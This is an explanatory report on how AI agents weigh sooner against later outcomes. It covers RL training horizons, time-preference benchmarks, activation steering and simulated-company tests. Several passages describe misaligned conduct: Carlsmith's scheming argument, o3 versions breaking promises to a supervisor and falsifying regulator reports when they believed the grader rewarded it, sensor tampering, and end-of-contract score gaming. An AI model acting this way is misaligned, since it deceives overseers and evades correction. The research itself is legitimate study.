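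### How developers train language-model agents

Language models do most of their learning in a first stage, by predicting the next word of existing text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) repeats a well-known comparison in which this kind of learning is the bulk of a cake and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. During this first stage, the model's output has no effect on the text that follows, so there are no consequences to discount. Anything the model learns about patience comes from the text, which includes both engineers' warnings about rust and mayors' reasons for postponing repairs.

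Later in training, developers use reinforcement learning. When they train chatbots on people's ratings, they usually treat a whole answer as one action with one reward, so the standard formula doesn't need a horizon or a discount factor. To improve reasoning and coding, developers now also use verifiable rewards, which come from a program that checks the result, for instance by running tests on the code.

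Agents take many actions before anyone can check the result. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the single-step problem of earlier training with the extended problem agents face, where they act repeatedly and see only part of the situation. For long workflows, NVIDIA's *Mastering Agentic Techniques* recommends scoring the whole sequence of actions. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Super model on about 1.2 million attempts at tasks, scored by 21 checking programs.

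The Chinese company DeepSeek has published how it used such a score to train R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and training compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each failure gets about −0.6. Every word of a successful attempt receives the same 1.7, whether it came first or last, which amounts to a discount factor of 1.

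Discounting by the word would work badly here because a factor of 0.99 would shrink the reward for a correct answer to about 1/23,000 of its size at the first word of a 1,000-word solution. *Lecture 5*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, describes similar reinforcement learning for Kimi 1.5, which the Chinese developer Moonshot announced on the same day as R1. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about how they reward their strongest models, so the absence of discounting is well documented for openly published training methods but less certain for theirs.

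Some developers discount rewards between an agent's turns. With a factor of 0.9 per turn, success is worth 0.59 after five turns and 0.35 after ten, so the agent learns to finish sooner. HackerNoon's *4 Counter-Intuitive Truths About Building Smarter AI Agents* describes experiments with GEM, an open-source collection of training environments, and calls an agent's sense of urgency "a trainable skill". An agent trained to finish a maintenance plan quickly could still write one that protects a bridge for fifty years.

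Training typically counts consequences in full until the end of the episode and not at all afterwards, which is closer to a short planning horizon than to a high discount rate. For example, an agent that repairs some software gets its reward if the tests pass, whether or not another programmer can still understand the code two years later.

### Where an episode really ends

That cut-off isn't always obvious. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes the "intuitive" episode, a natural unit such as one game or one conversation, from the "incentivized" episode, the period over which training pushes the model to optimize the consequences of its actions. If a developer rewards a customer-service model according to whether the customer renews a month later, the intuitive episode might be a ten-minute conversation, but the incentivized episode lasts a month.

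*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) showed that an AI system's time horizon can differ from the one its developer intended. Krueger and colleagues studied systems that can improve their results by changing the situations they will face later, as a news feed might do by changing its readers' tastes. The environment can contain an incentive to do this that is hidden from the learning algorithm, because the algorithm credits each action only with its immediate reward. The researchers built very simple environments, which they called "unit tests", to find out when such an incentive stops being hidden.

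Suppose taking a shortcut pays 1 extra now but lowers the next reward by 2. A learner with a discount factor of zero counts only the immediate reward, so it takes the shortcut every time. If the developer trains many copies, compares their total rewards every ten steps, and replaces the worst with duplicates of the best, a copy that always takes the shortcut gains 10 and loses 18 between comparisons. Copies that avoid the shortcut score higher and are duplicated. This selection makes the population more far-sighted even though each learner still has a discount factor of zero.

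Krueger and colleagues found this effect when they added an outer loop of this kind to short-sighted learners. Some learners of another common type failed the tests even without it. In a simulated recommendation system, the outer loop also raised scores by changing the users. The researchers removed the effect in their tests by moving learners between environments, so that they no longer faced the results of their own earlier actions.

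These were toy environments, but developers do something loosely similar when they compare versions of a product and keep the one whose users stay longest. A developer could train a model on ten-minute conversations and still select, over several releases, for the ability to bring customers back months later. This selection is probably a much weaker influence than training because it involves far fewer comparisons. A city could also benefit from such selection if it kept the bridge managers with the best ten-year records.

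### What a model might learn

Even if developers know exactly where the episode ends, they don't know what the model learned from it. It may have learned little more than habits for finishing tasks. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* points out that a learned motivation can be as narrow as wanting a closing bracket after an opening one, and that such motivations need not form a coherent long-term goal. An AI bridge manager with only such habits would have no fixed horizon. It would handle the fifty-year repair well if the decision resembled those in its training, and unpredictably otherwise.

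A model could instead learn to care about the score. Carlsmith calls such a model a reward-on-the-episode seeker. It would look only as far ahead as it believed the scoring extended, so it would neglect the deck if the damage came after the last inspection that counted toward the score. It would also have little reason to make sacrifices for power it could use only in a later episode.

Carlsmith's main concern is goals that extend beyond the episode. One argument for expecting them is that goals don't naturally have time limits. A model that has learned to value sound bridges has no obvious reason to stop valuing them once training has scored it. However, a model that gives up reward today for sounder bridges next year will score worse, so training should weaken the longer-term part of its goal. But a model that understands its situation might see that a low score will lead developers to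 change its goals, and so aim for a high score to protect its long-term goal. Carlsmith also considers whether training might produce a long-term goal because such a goal gives the model a reason to score well.

Carlsmith uses the term "scheming" for a model performing well in training in order to gain power later. In 2023 he estimated about a 25% chance that ordinary training methods would produce scheming in goal-directed AI systems sophisticated enough to do it. Developers could try to expose goals that extend beyond the current training episode by offering a model the chance to trade reward in that episode for a later gain, but a model that recognised the test could refuse.

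A model's motivations could also fall between caring about the score and planning to seize power. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training can favour equally. For example, a model that wants to be the version the developer keeps could score as highly as one that wants reward, but it would care about outcomes at least until the next release. All of these models can behave identically during training, so a city can't find out which kind of manager it has bought by watching it succeed at more training tasks.

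### Measuring reward-seeking

Researchers can tell such models apart by changing what a model believes about its score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during one reinforcement learning run. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so none of these versions was the model that OpenAI released.

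The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI evaluator Apollo Research, wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, about an imaginary world. In one set, the grader (the automated process that scores the model) rewards one coding style, while users prefer the opposite. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set, then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks. If each copy writes in the style it believes the grader rewards rather than the one users want, the model is seeking reward by the researchers' definition.

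They put the beliefs into training documents because a model might disbelieve a strange claim in its instructions or recognise it as a test. They gave the grader and another party conflicting preferences because a model that learned only what the grader liked might assume that users liked it too. They separately checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified that party on a set of short programming tasks.

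Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents set users against the developer, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little. In a subsequent test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then found that it could finish the task only by using it.

| | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
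|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of o3 | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later version of o3 | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version already broke the promise at close to the higher rate before it read any of the documents. Most of the gap between its two rates therefore comes from becoming honest when it believed honesty was to its advantage. A second test, about falsifying reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

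The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developer published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and found no such effect. This was a project for a training course, on a different model with its own training recipe, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result. But it suggests that this kind of reinforcement learning alone doesn't produce reward-seeking in every model.

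The main difficulty in using this measure to study time horizons is that it doesn't distinguish between two kinds of model. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, explains that some reward-seekers would value the grader's approval for itself, while others would pursue it to protect another aim, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Both would produce the same gap in the promise test, even though the first kind needs to consider only its next score and the second may be planning years ahead.

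The later o3 version's behaviour closely followed its beliefs about scoring, which gives some support to the view that institutions set an AI system's time horizon. A city might get such a model to plan fifty years ahead by convincing it that the score covers fifty years. But if the model believed that its real grader was a program checking this year's budget, it might give little weight to the city's stated wishes.

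The study did not test choices between sooner and later results, but its method could be adapted to do so. One copy of a model would learn that its grader rewards profit this quarter while its owners want profit over five years, and the other copy would learn the reverse. If both copies followed the grader, their apparent patience would depend on their beliefs about scoring. If both planned for five years, the model would have a longer horizon that did not depend on those beliefs.

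### Why some traits spread during training

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow because working out what the grader wants is useful in almost any task. A simple model of selection shows how quickly even a small advantage can add up. Suppose a model checks what the grader tests for in 30% of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time, and the rest succeed 50% of the time. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success, the share that checks the grader rises to

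0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 34%

after one round and to about 73% after ten. In its simplest form, the general rule is

change in a trait's average = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives a version of evolutionary biology's Price equation for reinforcement learning. The equation's estimates closely tracked how traits changed in language models during training. "Hitchhiking" here means the spread of a trait that the reward does not target but that tends to occur in successful attempts.

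Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team verified it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

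Suppose each of 1,000 rounds of training uses one environment. Each round in an environment multiplies the odds of a trick that works only there by 1.1, while every round multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by 1.01. With five environments, each trick gets 200 rounds and its odds rise about 190 million-fold, compared with 21,000-fold for reward-seeking. With 100 environments, each trick gets only ten rounds and its odds rise 2.6-fold, while the odds of reward-seeking still rise 21,000-fold. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with another toy model, in which reward-seeking can win with enough variety even if it starts out very rare.

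Training that scores only what happens within an episode puts concern for later consequences at a disadvantage. Protecting a bridge after the episode has been scored can't raise the score, so this concern can spread only if it accompanies behavior that does. That might happen if models that plan carefully for the long run also write better code. If rushed shortcuts earn more reward, short-sighted habits would spread instead. Researchers could test which occurs by measuring, at several points in training, how often a model recommends preventive maintenance and whether the attempts in which it does so tend to score well.

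The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on how the model behaves before it starts. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which strategies that are common at the start receive most of the reinforcement. A strategy that a model uses once in a million attempts will almost never appear in a group of eight attempts. Reinforcement learning may therefore strengthen patient behaviour only if the model has already learned it from human writing.

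### What longer training tasks would change

Developers could train agents on longer tasks, so that more of the consequences of an agent's actions occur within the training episode. An agent that runs a simulated city for fifty simulated years can learn that salt destroys an unsealed bridge deck, because the city has to pay for repairs before the agent's final score is calculated. This would reduce errors from poor foresight and directly reward maintenance, provided that the simulator models the effects of salt accurately.

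Simulation is necessary because reinforcement learning needs so many attempts. If each of Nemotron's 1.2 million attempts had lasted five real years, running them 1,000 at a time would have taken 6,000 years. Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that a task has to be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning thousands of copies of an agent can try it from the same starting point. Software repairs meet this condition, but building a company or winning an election does not, since the result may take months or years and nobody can replay the world to see which decision mattered.

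Developers are betting that skills from shorter tasks will carry over to longer ones. Patel doubts they will do so fully, partly because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him that models trained on short stretches of text can perform worse on long ones. Patel admits he may be reading too much into the remark. The remark also concerns models' ability, not their time preference.

Longer episodes also make a single final score less informative. If an agent takes 10,000 decisions and then fails, the method used for R1 penalises all 10,000 equally, including the good ones. Developers can add intermediate scores, but those bring back proxy measures, such as this year's inspection results. In a longer episode, an agent trained on the final outcome also has more time to profit from tampering with its sensors early on, the kind of plan that MONA's one-step training is meant to discourage.

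Every training episode ends, however long it is. An agent that runs a simulated city for ten years can raise its score by cancelling bridge maintenance in year nine, because the bridge decks won't fail until after year ten. If it learns to keep track of the end date, it may do the same near the end of a real contract. The developer can discourage this by including the condition of the bridges in year ten in the score. That requires a forecast of how long each deck will last, and an agent could learn to exploit the forecast's errors.

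## How AI models choose between sooner and later rewards

To find out how patient an AI bridge manager is, a city could ask it to choose between money now and more money later. Economists have questioned people this way for decades, and researchers have now tried it on dozens of language models. The answers reflect any patience a model picked up from human writing and later training, but they don't show which of the two it came from. Choosing money now also may not show impatience because, as Ramsey pointed out, anyone who can invest money should want it sooner, however much they care about the future.

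Early tests suggested that the models were impatient. Goli and Singh (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?*, found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less patient than people. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that the choices of OpenAI's later GPT-4o fitted a hyperbolic discounting curve, as human choices often do. Later tests of many more models gave different results.

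### Implied interest rates in 16 models

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Each prompt told the model that it was choosing for a user, who could have $100 now or a larger sum in a month, six months, a year or five years. The larger sum rose in small steps, from $101 to $120 for the one-year delay and from $111 to $250 for five years. This made 240 offers. The researchers put each offer to each model 20 times and swapped the order of the options in half the runs, in case the model favoured whichever came first.

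Suppose a model discounts at 5% a year. With continuous compounding, which adds interest at every instant, $100 grows to $105.13 in a year. A perfectly consistent model would take $100 now over $105 in a year, but would wait for $106. Real models switch less sharply, and might wait for $106 in 14 runs out of 20 and for $107 in 18. Fish and colleagues find the interest rate whose sharp switch comes closest to the model's actual choices, and call this rate the litmus score. The reliability score is 1 minus the remaining distance between that sharp switch and the model's choices, so it reaches 1 only if the model is perfectly consistent.

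A third score measures competency in a separate test, where the researchers add to the prompt that the user wants choices consistent with a particular interest rate, between 1% and 20%. The score is the share of choices the model gets right. The researchers used only the offers closest to the correct switching point, so rough guesses would not score well.

| Model | All delays | One month | One year | Five years |
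|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 4.4% | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 6.6% | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 24.8% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 12.2% | 9.9% | 12.6% |

Apart from Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, every model had an overall rate between 3.8% and 7.5%. Those are ordinary returns on money, so a model with no impatience could give the same answers if it assumed that the user would invest the $100. In one run, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month. Its stated reasons were that cash is useful in an emergency, the payer might default, the user might forget to claim the money, and $5 was not worth the trouble of keeping track. None of these is a pure time preference, though a model's explanation may not be what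 produced its choice.

Nine of the 16 models had their highest discount rate at the one-month delay, which looks like present bias. Fish and colleagues suggest that the models may instead be allowing for a fixed cost of waiting. If a model discounted at 9% a year and added $1.35 for the inconvenience of collecting money later, it would require $102.10 in a month or $158.20 in five years in place of $100 today. Those amounts imply annual rates of about 25% and just over 9%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's measured rates at the two delays are almost the same as these. At one year, the same calculation gives about 10%, while the measured rate was 12%, so a fixed cost could explain most, but not all, of the decline.

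Claude 4.5 Sonnet's discount rate rose from 5.7% for a one-year delay to 9.0% for a five-year delay, whereas a hyperbolic discounter's rate would keep falling as the delay grew. The test couldn't detect plan reversals, because they appear only when both payments lie in the future and the smaller sum was always available immediately.

The answers were fairly stable. Reliability was at least 0.80 for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, and it tended to be higher in newer models. The researchers also gave six of the models 36 versions of the prompt, each with a different name for the user. Differences between models accounted for about 98% of the variation in the implied rate, and the name had no significant effect overall. Among the six, only Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate differed between men's and women's names, which could matter to a bank that used the model to advise savers.

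The 15 models tested scored between 0.94 and 1 on competency. This is good evidence for the simplest version of the view that institutions set the horizon, since almost all of these models will apply a discount rate that the user states. But the test questions included both amounts and the date. If a city tells an AI agent that manages its bridges to discount at 2%, the agent has to work out for itself what a crack will cost in 2060, and has to keep applying that rate through thousands of decisions in which nobody mentions it.

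The discount rates are weaker evidence about whether a model would resist being replaced. A rate of 5% corresponds to a yearly discount factor of about 0.95, the threshold for resisting in the simple shutdown example, but the models here were choosing for someone else and had nothing of their own to lose.

### From five years to thirty

Small differences between these rates matter a great deal for infrastructure. With continuous compounding, an amount A due in t years is worth

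V = A × e^(−rt)

today. A benefit 30 years away keeps 32% of its value at GPT-5 mini's 3.8% and about 3% at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 11.4%. Suppose sealing a bridge deck for $200,000 saves a $1 million repair in 30 years. The break-even rate is 5.36%. Claude 4.5 Opus, at 5.3%, would just seal the deck, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 5.4%, would just defer. A city that switched supplier could reverse its maintenance policy without anyone having decided to.

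This assumes that the rates hold over 30 years, but Fish and colleagues tested no delay longer than five years. The assumption makes a large difference for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, whose overall rate of 11.3% leaves about 3% of the value after 30 years, while its five-year rate of 9.0% leaves about 7%. If the rate kept falling with longer delays, the share would be higher still. The researchers trust the ranking of the models more than the exact numbers, and they leave open how far an implied interest rate applies in other settings.

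### A questionnaire that gives much higher rates

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models the Kirby questionnaire, a test psychologists often use with people. It has 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one in one week to about six months. The answers yield k, the steepness of discounting in the hyperbolic formula, per day of delay. The models' k values were below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for humans. The models' discounting was therefore three to eight times less steep than people's, the opposite of what Goli and Singh found with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

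A model whose k is one-eighth of the human figure is more patient than people on this questionnaire but still very impatient by the standards of EconEvals. Its k is about 0.0016 a day, or 58% a year in simple interest, so it would choose $100 now over anything less than $158 in a year. The table shows what $100 due later is worth today under each measure.

| | Due in 1 year | Due in 5 years | Due in 30 years |
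|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest EconEvals rate (3.8%) | $96 | $83 | $32 |
| Highest EconEvals rate (11.4%) | $89 | $57 | $3 |
| Kirby k of 0.0016 | $63 | $26 | $5 |
| Human k of 0.013 | $17 | $4 | $0.70 |

At one year, the two tests seem to describe different kinds of agents. At 30 years, the model with a k of 0.0016 falls inside the EconEvals range, because the discount rate falls with delay in the hyperbolic formula but stays constant in the exponential one. Neither test included delays that long, so the agreement in the last column comes from the formulas rather than the models' choices.

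The choice of formula accounts for only part of the gap at short delays. On the Kirby questionnaire, the offer that takes the most patience to accept is $55 in 117 days instead of $54 today, a return of about 5.8% a year. A model that really discounted at GPT-5's 4.9% would wait for the larger reward on all 27 questions, including this one. A model with a k of 0.0016 would take the $54. It would also take $67 today over $75 in 119 days, even though waiting would return about 37% a year.

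Several differences between the tests could explain this. The Kirby sums never exceed $85, and Thaler's respondents discounted small sums much more steeply than large ones. The delays are short, so any fixed premium for waiting becomes a huge yearly rate. The tests also used different models. Those that Rios-Sialer and colleagues discuss in connection with the questionnaire include versions with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the leading systems have. When the researchers had the models reason step by step, the smaller one showed more present bias and the larger one became unexpectedly patient.

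Comparing a model's discount rate on one instrument with people's rate on another is therefore unreliable. The human k of 0.013 implies simple interest of about 475% a year, yet people who gave those answers would still refuse to borrow at that rate. If the questionnaire exaggerates human impatience, it may exaggerate the models' impatience too. Comparing models with people on the same questionnaire is safer, though the results hold only for the models tested.

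### Choices under a deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether a model notices that an outcome will come too late to be useful, which a discount rate can't show. Their 960 prompts offered a choice between an investment that would pay $20,000 in six months and one that would pay $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. With no deadline, anyone who discounts at less than about 17% a year should choose even the $100,000. When the researchers set a deadline between one and five years away, only the six-month option could pay out in time.

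The researchers mainly tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When given a deadline that the ten-year option could not meet, the model still picked that option between 47% and 53% of the time. The split was nearly even because its answers mostly depended on the order in which the options appeared, and the size of the reward made almost no difference. Without a deadline, its preference was stable whichever option came first.

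The researchers also ran the test on 29 other models. Only leading commercial ones chose correctly at least 95% of the time, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4. The smaller Claude models did so with a crude either-or rule that stopped working when the deadlines were longer.

The small model failed to use a fact in its instructions when it chose $500,000 in ten years, but someone who saw only the choice would call it very patient. As-if discounting is the opposite case, in which poor foresight looks like impatience. A bridge manager with the same fault as the small model might pay for a 40-year coating on a bridge that the city plans to demolish in five years. That manager would score as very patient on a test of discount rates, so a city would need to check separately that the manager can use dates correctly.

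### Changing a model's patience with words

Like a stated interest rate, instructions that never mention interest can change a model's choices. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapted the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could have one treat at once or a better reward if they waited. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. At each simulated minute, the prompt gave the elapsed time and the agent chose to wait or eat. Eating earned 1 point and ended the run, while waiting to the end earned 2.

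Over 19,200 runs, 76% of the agents waited to the end, and about half of those that gave in did so at the very start. The researchers' description of each agent strongly affected whether it waited. In any given minute, the odds of eating were 66 times higher for an agent playing a child than for one playing an adult. Agents described as craving sweets gave in far more often than those described as neutral about them. When the researchers removed both age and craving from the descriptions, nearly every agent waited. Most of the impatience therefore came from the model playing the character it was given.

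Two other changes had smaller effects. Agents that could see what others did gave in more often, and isolating them cut the odds of eating in any given minute by 22%. Some agents also had a tool for asking themselves questions before they answered. Requiring them to use it raised the odds of eating by 42%, although the researchers had expected it to help them hold out. A city that made its AI manager question every plan before acting could not assume that this would make the manager more far-sighted.

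These results come from one small model in a game with no real stakes. They matter for institutions mainly because job descriptions contain similar hints. Prompting a system to act as a dynamic turnaround manager may also make it show the impatience that people associate with the role, although Manakina and colleagues did not test business personas.

Reasoning before answering can make a model's choices more consistent. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether models obey basic rules of rational choice, such as preferring A to C if they prefer A to B and B to C. Models that reasoned first obeyed the rules more often than models that answered at once, which often broke them. But even the models that reasoned first had a limited grasp of how money loses value over time.

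That finding casts some doubt on the time-preference results, many of which come from models with their reasoning mode switched off. But Fish and colleagues tested the Claude models in that condition too, and Claude 4.5 Opus still had a reliability of 0.95. Their prompt asked the models to explain their thinking, which may have had some of the same effect as the reasoning mode. The reliability score also measures consistency only within one type of question, so a model could apply a 5% discount rate to every $100 question and still have no coherent preference across a wider range of choices.

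Reasoning also made models easier to influence. When Tak and colleagues told a reasoning model to feel fear, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. Fear makes people more cautious too, but much less so, and softer wording did not reliably reduce the model's overreaction. These choices involved risk rather than delay, but people often prefer money now because a later payment might never arrive. An anxious tone in a prompt might well make a model favor sooner rewards for the same reason.

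### Changing a model's patience from the inside

Activation steering can also change a model's choices. It alters the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer and leaves its instructions unchanged. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) applied it to Qwen3-32B, a larger open model from Alibaba.

The researchers began with pairs of short-term and long-term answers to the same question. For example, a prompt about planning a project could be followed by what the team can deliver in the next 30 days or by the position it wants to hold in ten years. They fed both kinds of answer to the model, recorded its internal activity, and subtracted the short-term average from the long-term average to get a direction in the model's internal space. While the model answered new questions, they added a multiple of this direction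 to its activity to push it towards the long term, or subtracted a multiple to push it towards the short term.

None of the training pairs involved choosing between sums of money paid at different times. The researchers then tested the steered model on such choices, with delays from one hour to ten years and later sums between 1 and 100 times the immediate one. They calculated how many later dollars per immediate dollar it took for the model to choose the later payment, averaged over all the delays.

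| | Dollars wanted later for each dollar now | Share of choices for the later sum |
|---|---|---|
| Steered to the short term | 8.34 | 36% |
| Not steered | 2.67 | 55% |
| Steered to the long term | 1.12 | 80% |

Steering had most of its effect at long delays. When the later sum was ten years away, the model steered towards the short term always took the immediate sum, even when the later one was 100 times as large. The model steered towards the long term chose the later sum once it reached a little under $180 for each $100 offered now, which implies a discount rate of about 6% a year. At that delay, the strongest steering towards patience gave the model a rate similar to those of the unsteered models in EconEvals.

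When Mráz and Shenk pushed the model by the same amount in random directions, its choices moved much less and not consistently either way, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance would have had the same effect. It is less clear what the original direction represents. Long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and less urgent than short-term ones, so the researchers may have been adjusting a general style of answering, of which patience is only one part.

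Strong steering can also damage other abilities. On a test of planning multi-day trips, moderate steering towards the long term made the itineraries more sensible, but the strongest long-term steering made them worse, as did steering towards the short term. Rios-Sialer and colleagues saw a similar limit in the smaller Qwen model, where steering multiplied the relative odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4 before the quality of the text began to fall.

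They also tried to find where in the model the preference forms. They could tell long-term from short-term answers 99% of the time by reading the activity of just one of the several dozen layers through which the model processes text. Steering worked best a few layers earlier and had much less effect at the layer that was easiest to read. A regulator may therefore be unable to correct a model's time horizon at the layer where it is easiest to detect. A readable preference also doesn't guarantee sensible choices, since the same model kept picking investments that missed the deadline.

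Mráz and Shenk did not compare steering with simply telling the model to think long-term, so their results don't show whether steering offers an institution anything that an instruction can't. The competency scores in EconEvals suggest that a plain sentence naming an interest rate is quite effective. Steering could be more useful where a model stops following its instructions, for example over a long series of decisions. But anyone with access to the model's internals could also use steering to make it more short-sighted without leaving a trace in its prompts, which is why Mráz and Shenk call for access controls and monitoring.

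### Whether the answers predict conduct

Questionnaire answers would matter little if models behaved differently at work. The most careful comparison of answers and behavior is *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026), which measured the weight three open models gave to their own earnings, another player's earnings, inequality and the environment. It did not measure time preference with questionnaires, so its findings apply to patience only by analogy.

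Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 took a set of 15 choice tests, most of them adapted from tests that economists and psychologists use on people. The same models then played three games of one to five rounds against a scripted partner. In one game, the players paid into a fund that benefited both. In another, they risked a loss if their joint contributions were too small. In the third, they drew on a shared resource that could collapse.

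All three models gave the other player's money about as much weight as their own on the choice tests, but almost none in the games. Their concern for the environment was also high on the tests and much lower in most of the games. These differences persisted in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning doesn't explain them. The models divided money fairly when asked to, but kept more for themselves when a decision involved several competing aims.

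Abels and colleagues described 24 sets of priorities to the models, and the models' choices broadly followed them. But when told to care only about the environment, the models gave it a weight in their choices (where 1 means nothing else counted) of 0.95 on the tests, 0.99 in the game about avoiding a loss and 0.42 in the game with a shared resource. If instructions to be patient work just as unevenly, an AI manager told to protect the next fifty years might do so in one department's budget and not in another's.

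Watching the models play was more informative. The researchers fitted a mathematical description to a model's choices in one game and used it to predict that model's choices in another. These predictions were generally at least as accurate as predictions that assumed the model followed its instructions perfectly.

Their method could help researchers study patience because it separates two things that a questionnaire mixes together. One setting in the description is a discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rounds in every decision. Another is the chance that the model ignores later rounds altogether in a given decision. Suppose taking 3 extra tokens now means losing 4 in the next round. A player that gives the next round half weight counts the loss as 2 and always takes the tokens. A player that ignores the next round in half of its decisions takes them half of the time. If the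 loss rises to 7, the first player counts it as 3.5 and stops taking the tokens, but the second still takes them half of the time.

The two players need different remedies. A city could lower the first player's discount rate, but that wouldn't help the second, which needs a reminder to look ahead before each decision. Abels and colleagues found that their predictions got worse when they assumed perfect planning and almost error-free choice. That comparison removed discounting, one-step planning and several kinds of error at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

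A city could use the same approach to test an AI model before letting it manage bridge maintenance. The city would give the model a simulated budget, fit the two settings to its decisions, and check whether those settings predict its decisions under a different budget. The simulation would have to include some repairs that a steep discounter would defer but a forgetful planner would sometimes make, because otherwise the test couldn't distinguish the two.

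## How AI agents run simulated businesses

A business manager has to spot an investment worth making, pay for it, and keep the firm solvent until the money comes back. Since 2025, researchers have built several simulated companies to test whether AI agents can do this, and many of the agents have lost most of their money.

Impatience, poor foresight or the target the researchers set could each explain such a result. Impatience looks unlikely in most of these simulations because they are short. Even at 11.4% a year, the highest overall discount rate in Fish and colleagues' questions about money, a payment 500 days away keeps more than 85% of its value. A manager with that rate would still make any investment that doubled its money within a year. But most of the models in the simulations are newer than the ones Fish and colleagues tested, and a model may be less patient when running a business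 than its answers suggest.

### A start-up with 500 days to run

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tested 16 models by having each run a fictional software company that starts with $1 million in cash and no customers. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers for 500 simulated days. Its score is the cash it holds at the end, and the run stops early if the company goes bankrupt. Advertising and research cost money immediately, but subscription payments come in later. The agent can't see how satisfied its customers are and has to infer it from cancellations, complaints and social media posts.

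Each model had three attempts. The table shows some of the results.

| | Final cash in best run | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based baseline | $15.8 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 of 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $44,000 | 0 of 3 |
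| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 |

Only Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 finished any run above $1 million. None of them beat the baseline, a simple program that keeps prices fixed, concentrates on a few groups of customers and buys computing capacity based on recent use. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the researchers tried many versions of the program in the simulator and reported the best one.

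The researchers then told agents to maximise their cash over 50 days instead of 500. If impatience had been the problem, this should have helped, because all the consequences that counted were now near. Yet none of the models they tested finished with more cash than it started with. Chen and colleagues conclude that most models are weak at coordinating decisions even towards a short-term goal. That is probably right, but a company that starts with no customers may need more than 50 days to recover its initial costs. The paper's main text doesn't report how a rule-based strategy performed over 50 days, so it's unclear whether any strategy could have made a profit.

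The models also ran the company in very different ways. Fable 5 kept revising its plan until the last weeks. It put 88% of its development money into improvements for particular groups of customers, which competitors are slower to match, while Grok 4.20 put in 11%. Opus 4.8 explored widely at first, became passive once it had cash reserves, and lost all its customers partway through. Opus 4.7 narrowed its options much earlier and repeatedly chose to spend less, wait and protect its cash, but it lost 93% of its money even in its best run.

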